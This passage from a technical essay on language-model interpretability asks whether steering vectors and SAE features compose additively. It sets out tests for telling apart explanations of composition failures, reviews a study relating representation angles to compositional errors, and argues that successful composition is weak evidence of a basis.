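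The original directions compose and the diagonals don't, although both pairs span the same plane. A researcher who tested only the diagonals would see them fail but wouldn't know that a better pair existed or where to find it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a failure predicts a somewhat different pattern, so additional runs can often separate them.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test that separates it |
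|---|---|---|
| The directions aren't the units | The model's state for both traits differs from the sum in the same way in separate samples | Steer with the shift from a prompt for both traits, and with the sum of the single-trait shifts |
| Contaminated vectors | The interaction changes when the training examples change | Re-extract both vectors from new examples with tone and wording balanced |
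| Wrong layer | The failure occurs at some layers and not at others where both vectors work | Repeat the four conditions at each of those layers |
| Too much strength | Effects add at low strengths, then fail as coherence drops | Sweep both strengths, including sums scaled to the length of one vector |
| Normalisation | Any second vector of the same length weakens the first | Replace the second vector with random ones that have the same length and angles |
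| A learned link between the concepts | One vector alone brings out both traits | Remove the overlap, then steer again and measure both traits |
| Saturation | The joint effect falls short only near a limit | Use games in which the model starts further from the limit |
| The game's own logic | The interaction changes with the payoffs | Use payoffs for which the two traits shouldn't interact |
| A quirk of one SAE | The failure disappears with another dictionary | Repeat with SAEs trained from other seeds and by other methods |

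The strength sweep should come first because it is cheap and can show whether incoherent text or a ceiling is to blame.

Re-extracting the vectors gives the clearest result when the new ones point in different directions from the old ones but steer about as well, as Braun's did when he changed the type of prompt. If several such versions of the altruism vector all show the same interaction with the expectation vector, a quirk of one set of examples can't explain it. If the interaction varies across versions, it depends more on the particular vectors than on the concepts they represent.

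If two features fail to compose, repeating the test with a second SAE is useful, since absorption could cause the failure in one dictionary and not another. Changing only the seed isn't enough, because SAEs with the same sparsity rule share a tendency towards absorption. A failure could therefore appear under every seed and still come from the training method.

A comparison pair would help with everything the table doesn't cover. The researcher could choose two traits whose combined state is known to be close to the sum of their separate states, then steer at the same layer as for cooperation, using vectors with the same lengths and the same angle between them as the cooperation vectors. If that pair composes and the cooperation vectors don't, general damage from steering is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

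A failure to compose is evidence against the claim about units specifically only if it persists in these tests and the model's own state for both traits also differs from the sum of the two vectors. Without that comparison, researchers have ruled out only the other explanations they tested. Even with it, the result counts only against these two directions. It doesn't show that the model has no units or that SAE features are better candidates than contrastive vectors.

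### Angles that predict errors

Some evidence suggests that models combine concepts less reliably when their representations overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict which combinations a model would get wrong from the angles between the parts, without running the model on the combinations. Their measure of interference for n directions is

max over i of (1/n) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

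where j runs over the other directions. For two directions it is half the absolute value of their cosine.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, they trained small transformers from scratch on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", and tested them on combinations they hadn't seen. In the second, language models answered two-step questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The researchers measured the angle between the activations at the last token of the two simple questions ("author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell"). In the third, models recalled facts in ten languages, and the researchers compared the activation for the English version of each fact with a set of directions for the target language. For the language models, the researchers kept only cases where the model got the simple parts right.

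They ranked the combinations by interference and scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is higher when the failures are concentrated near the top. A random ranking would get a score equal to the model's failure rate. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the correlation between interference and a correct answer.

| Task | Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference | Correlation |
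|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Width 12, trained on 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 | −0.283 |
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 | −0.288 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 | −0.088 |

The pattern is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is correct. Grouping the two-step questions into bins by interference raises the correlation's magnitude to almost 0.9, but mostly because averaging removes the differences between questions in the same bin. For fact recall, the ranking beat chance in all ten languages in Llama 3.2 3B, and in 19 of 20 combinations of language and model in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The exception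 was Chinese in Qwen, which may store some facts directly in Chinese.

The result for two-step questions also depends on an adjustment to the data. Activations cluster by type of prompt, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this subtraction, the correlation in Llama 3.2 3B changes sign, from −0.210 to 0.178. They explain that the clusters differ in both difficulty and typical angle, and that these differences hide the relationship within each cluster. This explanation is plausible, and the method also worked in OLMo and Qwen, where an algorithm chose the clusters.

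The study can't show that overlap causes the errors, because it never changes the angles between representations. Similar concepts may have similar representations and also be easier to confuse, in which case the angle would predict errors without causing them. Lu and colleagues ruled out some alternatives in SCAN. The relationship between overlap and errors mostly held among commands with the same number of parts, and interference predicted errors better than word frequency or co-occurrence did in 11 of 13 settings.

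They also trained models of the same size on identical data with different random seeds, and kept 75 that made enough errors to analyse. If overlap causes errors, a model's own angles should predict its errors better than another model's angles do. For each model, they ranked all 75 sets of angles by how well the angles predicted its errors, with 75 as the best rank. A model's own angles ranked 42.07 on average, compared with 38 expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. Most of what the angles predict seems to be common to every model trained on the same commands, which fits the idea that some combinations are harder. The models were right 98.55% of the time on average, so each ranking is based on few errors, and noise may have hidden a larger difference.

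The theory behind the study doesn't settle the question either. Lu and colleagues accept that an ideal set of probes can read overlapping concepts without error, but argue that a real model's probes are imperfect. They prove an upper limit on the resulting error, which grows with the overlap between the active directions. For two directions of length 1, the part of the limit that depends on overlap is proportional to √(1 + |c|), where c is the cosine between them, so raising c from 0 to 0.5 increases that part by 22%. The limit doesn't predict how large the error will actually be.

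Savietto and colleagues found a similar relationship in their three vision-language models, where overlap between concept vectors was associated with more errors in tasks such as visual search. They also showed that the vectors affect what the models report. Replacing "red" with "blue" in the activations made Qwen describe a red rose as blue. But that intervention doesn't change the angle between the two colours' vectors. Red and orange also look alike, so a model might confuse them for reasons unrelated to the overlap between their vectors.

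To test whether overlap causes the errors, one could train several copies of a small model with a penalty that pushes chosen pairs of concepts apart. If errors fell for those pairs but not for others, overlap would be a likely cause. In the control copies, the penalty should push apart an equal number of unrelated pairs, in case it improves the model generally.

If the causal reading is right, a failure to compose is even weaker evidence that the directions are not units. Two directions could both be units and still overlap, and so interfere whenever they are active together, like the three features in the plane. Researchers should expect some failures even from a model that uses the directions they are testing.

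### Why success is weak evidence

Successful composition doesn't establish a basis either. Feng and colleagues added an "inventive" vector to a nearly perpendicular "nervous" vector. With both vectors, the model scored 87.9 for inventiveness and 44.8 for nervousness. Each vector alone produced scores of 88.4 and 45.6 on its own trait, and the unsteered model scored 63.3 and 13.0. The side effect on a third trait, carelessness, was also close to the sum of the separate side effects. This is nearly ideal composition, and the paper concludes that the vectors form a coherent algebraic system.

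Successful composition is evidence for a basis only if arbitrary directions with equally strong effects wouldn't compose just as well. Two unrelated directions might, because they would be nearly perpendicular too, and if they also affect different behaviours, they have little opportunity to interfere.

If a model responds smoothly, any two directions will appear to compose when the steering is weak enough. Each vector's effect shrinks in proportion to its strength, but the interaction shrinks in proportion to the product of the two strengths. Suppose each vector changes a score by 20 points at full strength and the interaction is −12 points. At a quarter of that strength, each effect is about 5 points and the interaction is about −0.75, which most experiments would miss.

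Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can't always identify a single steering vector. If adding a direction n doesn't change what later layers compute, then v and v + n have the same effect, and we can't tell from behaviour which one the model uses. Likewise, if neither n₁ nor n₂ affects later layers, then v₁ + n₁ and v₂ + n₂ compose exactly as well as v₁ and v₂ do. The proof relies on a linear approximation near a given activation, and a direction that has no effect for one prompt might matter for another. Testing on varied prompts should therefore rule out some candidates, though many may remain.

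Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with contrastive vectors for five traits, such as formality, then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Adding the random vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But if the contrastive vectors were much longer than 1, the random vector altered them only slightly.

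The paper also compares each contrastive vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The paper takes this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. However, the effect sizes compare the vectors with each other and not with the unsteered model, so it is also possible that neither vector did much. The sign of the direction of greatest variation is also arbitrary, and if reversing it made no difference to sentiment, that direction wasn't steering sentiment.

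These problems can make the test much less informative. The invented probabilities at the start of this section included a 10% chance that directions which aren't units compose. If that chance is 70% instead, and well-tested units compose 81% of the time, a success raises the probability that the directions are units from 50% to only 54%. A failure lowers it to 39%, rather than 17%.

A success is more informative if other directions could have failed the same test. Researchers could increase the steering strengths until random pairs with comparable effects start to interact, then test the altruism and expectation vectors at those strengths. They could also test the diagonals of the same plane, v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, scaled to the same length as the original vectors. If the original pair still composed and the diagonals didn't, that would be evidence that the model treats the original directions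 differently from others in the plane. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern held for many pairs of traits chosen in advance.
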